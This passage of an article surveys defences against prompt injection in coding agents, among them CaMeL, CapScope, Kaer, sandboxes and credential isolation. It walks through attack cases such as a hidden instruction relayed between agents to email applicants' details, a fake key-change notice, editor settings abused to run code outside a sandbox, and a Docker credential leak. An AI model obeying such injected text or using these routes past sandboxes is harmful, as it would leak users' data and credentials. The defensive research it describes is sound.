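An instruction in the email to forward the whole inbox has no effect, because the program has no step that forwards anything. At worst, it can produce a wrong address, which the policy is meant to catch. The plan corresponds to the parsed SQL command, and the address corresponds to the value in the placeholder. Tasks of this kind therefore have a defence that doesn't depend on recognising attacks, even though the models inside it are as easy to confuse as before.

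Maloyan and Namiot report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, with provable security. An unprotected agent would also fail some of the remaining 23%, so the defence accounts for only part of that shortfall. Without a defence, DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed 89.5% in the *AutoDojo* tests, but CaMeL's result came from a different model. AgentDojo's 97 tasks, as *CapLite* (2026) describes them, involve office work, Slack messages, banking and travel, but not coding.

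Someone also has to write and update the policies, and policies that often require user confirmation bring back the approval fatigue that CaMeL was meant to avoid.

The guarantee can also disappear when agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. An instruction hidden in the database never reached the planning models of the first two. But the coordinator included the retrieved text in its request to the third agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

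Their remedy is a second channel between the agents, so that retrieved values travel separately from instructions. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the extra channel. The last improvement is small, but an attacker who knew about the gap would target it. The problem is relevant to coding agents because they increasingly hand parts of a job to other agents.

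### Why code is a harder case

CaMeL works best when the planner can foresee the steps. In the web shop, the agent didn't know which file to open until the test had failed, and it looked up the rounding library only because of what it found in that file. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a fundamental limitation of these designs is that they struggle when untrusted data itself specifies the sequence of actions.

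A planner can partly get round this by preparing for many possibilities, as Foerster and colleagues did for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading unprotected ones. Hostile content could no longer add a step, but it could still influence which branch the agent took. For instance, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could get the agent to click through to the attacker's site.

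A similar plan for the web shop could be to run the tests, read the file named in the failure, have the quarantined model write a corrected version, save it, and run the tests again. The planner could write this plan without reading any of the repository, so a bug report could not add an upload step to it.

CaMeL has difficulty with the corrected file, which the interpreter would label untrusted because the quarantined model wrote it after reading the bug report and the source code. A policy that forbids saving untrusted text would prevent the agent from fixing anything. A policy that allows it lets the bug report influence the new code, which the next test run executes. Unlike a surname in a database query, which is only treated as data, the output of a coding task is itself a program. CaMeL could therefore stop an attacker from using a bug report to steal credentials directly, but the attacker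 could still use the older method of getting a flaw into the software.

FIDES, a related design from 2025, chooses one action at a time, which suits unpredictable tasks better. But it still hides tool results from the planner, which would have to choose the next step in a repair without reading the error message. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises both CaMeL and FIDES as too rigid because they build the split between two models into their architecture.

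*Kaer* (2026), a design for groups of agents, lets the planner revise its plan but limits what other agents can tell it about a failure. An agent that can't finish its part picks a message from a fixed set. Conventional software accepts the revised plan only if it satisfies every policy. A hijacked coding agent that could write freely might persuade the planner to run a script that leaks API keys. With *Kaer*, it can report little more than that some data is missing, and the planner decides where to get it. The restriction presumably also makes it harder to report an unusual but genuine error.

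### Permissions fixed before the agent reads anything

Other defences let the model read whatever it needs but limit its tool calls. Fu and colleagues list several, including Progent, which checks each call against programmable rules, and IsolateGPT, which runs untrusted extensions in separate contexts. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes how CapScope, built specifically for coding agents, turns Hardy's idea of a capability into a check in the harness.

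Before any agent opens a file, a model reads the developer's request and the project's file names, and predicts which files and commands the job will need. The harness turns this prediction into a fixed upper limit on permissions. Each agent then receives only some of the permissions within that limit. For example, one agent can run the tests but not edit code, and another can edit code in one folder. When an agent requests a tool call, the harness checks it against that agent's permissions and ignores the reason for the request.

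If test output contains a false notice that a signing key has changed and must be replaced in the source code, a list of forbidden commands won't block the edit, because editing a source file is normal. Under CapScope, the agent that reads the notice has no permission to edit anything.

Bouras and colleagues compared four arrangements on five small Python repairs, with 75 runs for each.

| Limits on the agents | Runs in which the injected action happened | Successful repairs | Average time |
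|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden paths and commands | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One set of permissions for the job, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The model requested the injected action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, so the drop to three successful attacks came from the permissions rather than better judgement. Agents often repeated blocked requests, which partly explains why the repairs took twice as long. All three successful attacks used the AGENTS.md instruction file, whose text could influence how the coordinating agent divided the work.

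The repair didn't require the injected actions in this test, so a permission check could stop them. It wouldn't stop an attacker who asked for a subtle flaw in the file under repair, because the agent already has permission to edit that file. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that CapScope can't prevent the misuse of a permission the agent needs. It also doesn't keep files secret, and an agent allowed to run the tests can run any code they contain. The researchers recommend a sandbox for those problems. The experiment used a single, fairly small model, and nobody has tried CapScope on a long job such as moving a project to a new framework, where predicting the permissions would be much harder.

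### Sandboxes, credentials and network limits

A sandbox limits the damage from an action whether a model or a malicious test requested it. If the web shop's agent runs in a sandbox that holds no passwords, and can write only to the project folder and connect only to an approved package registry, an attacker who submits a hostile bug report can damage the project but has little to steal. Products differ considerably in the protection they provide. *Inside the Scaffold* (April 2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found that agents without containers used very different safety measures, with no agreed standard.

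A sandbox can fail because of its own bugs, as in the two vulnerabilities in Claude Code's sandbox that the AI Now Institute cites. It can also fail while working as designed. On 21 July, *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported research into this second kind of failure, in which programs on the host outside the sandbox read what the agent has written inside it.

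The editor settings behind IDEsaster show how this could happen. A sandboxed agent may still be allowed to change these settings, and the developer's editor, which runs outside the sandbox, then starts whatever program they name. The attacker's code runs with the developer's full privileges without having to break out of the sandbox.

Engineers can make such settings files read-only for the agent, or set the editor to request approval before it acts on a changed one. They can't block the route entirely, because coding agents are meant to produce files that somebody will use outside the sandbox. A developer who runs the finished program on their own machine is also trusting the agent's output.

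Keeping credentials out of the sandbox is another good precaution, but it depends on the software that holds them. Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in small virtual machines, while a separate program on the host keeps the real API keys and adds them to the agent's requests. PCQuest reports that Peyton Kennedy of Endor Labs found a flaw in this arrangement (CVE-2026-136998). A developer approved the network addresses to which a third-party "agent kit" could send a key, but if the kit later changed, the host program could send the key to an unapproved address without asking again.

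The flaw affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. It was present from version 0.43.0 until Docker fixed it in 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. Kennedy demonstrated it with a test key for Anthropic, and there is no confirmation of widespread attacks. The agent never had to leave its virtual machine. Like Plugin4Shell, this was a conventional failure to check that something still matched what the developer had approved, and the fix was to enforce the approved addresses.

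Limiting what a credential can do reduces the harm if it leaks. A token that opens only one public repository and expires the same day is much less useful to a thief than the developer's own login. Network limits also help, but an agent usually needs at least one connection to do its job, and an attacker may be able to use that connection, as in Comment and Control.

### What the official advice would rule out

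David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends four kinds of measure. Developers should learn about prompt injection, and the people responsible for a system's security should accept that no product will remove the risk. Designers should rely mainly on conventional software that restricts what the system can do. They can also make injection harder, for instance by marking outside text as data, but should be wary of filters for known phrases, because attackers can reword them endlessly. Finally, they should record what the model reads and does, and investigate failed tool calls.

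The last suggestion makes the calculation about repeated attempts less discouraging. An attacker who needs 500 attempts against one company will probably leave hundreds of odd events in the company's records, and someone may notice after the first ten. The suggestion helps much less against an attacker who first practises on their own copy of the agent, as SkillJect did with poisoned skills.

David C repeats a simple design rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The AI Now Institute gives stricter advice to organisations with safety-critical operations. It would keep untrusted data away from agents that can run code, reach sensitive systems or inform security decisions, and from any agent whose output goes unchecked into an automated process. The table shows what both rules,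 taken literally, would mean for work that developers already give to agents.

| Work | Dropping privileges to the author's | AI Now's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a customer's bug report on the developer's laptop | Ruled out, since the customer can't use the laptop | Ruled out |
| Fixing it in an isolated copy of a public project and proposing the change | Allowed, since anyone may copy the project and propose changes | Ruled out, since the agent runs code |
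| Reviewing an outside library for vulnerabilities, with read access to that library only | Allowed | Ruled out, since the result informs a security decision |
| Summarising ordinary bug reports for a developer to read | Allowed, if the agent sees nothing the reporters can't | Allowed, if the agent has no other access |

Neither rule permits the way many developers work now. Restricting agents to a company's own code wouldn't satisfy the rules, because nearly every project uses outside libraries, and agents read those libraries' documentation and error messages.

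AI Now Institute researchers also discourage relying on people to approve each action, because tired or inexperienced staff would approve harmful ones. This removes the exception that Meta's Rule of Two makes for supervised agents. It may be reasonable for a power station or a hospital to give up most uses of coding agents. The web shop has less at stake, so the rule about privileges suits it better. Its agent could still fix the discount in an isolated copy, but the developer would have to treat the proposed change as suspiciously as code from a stranger.
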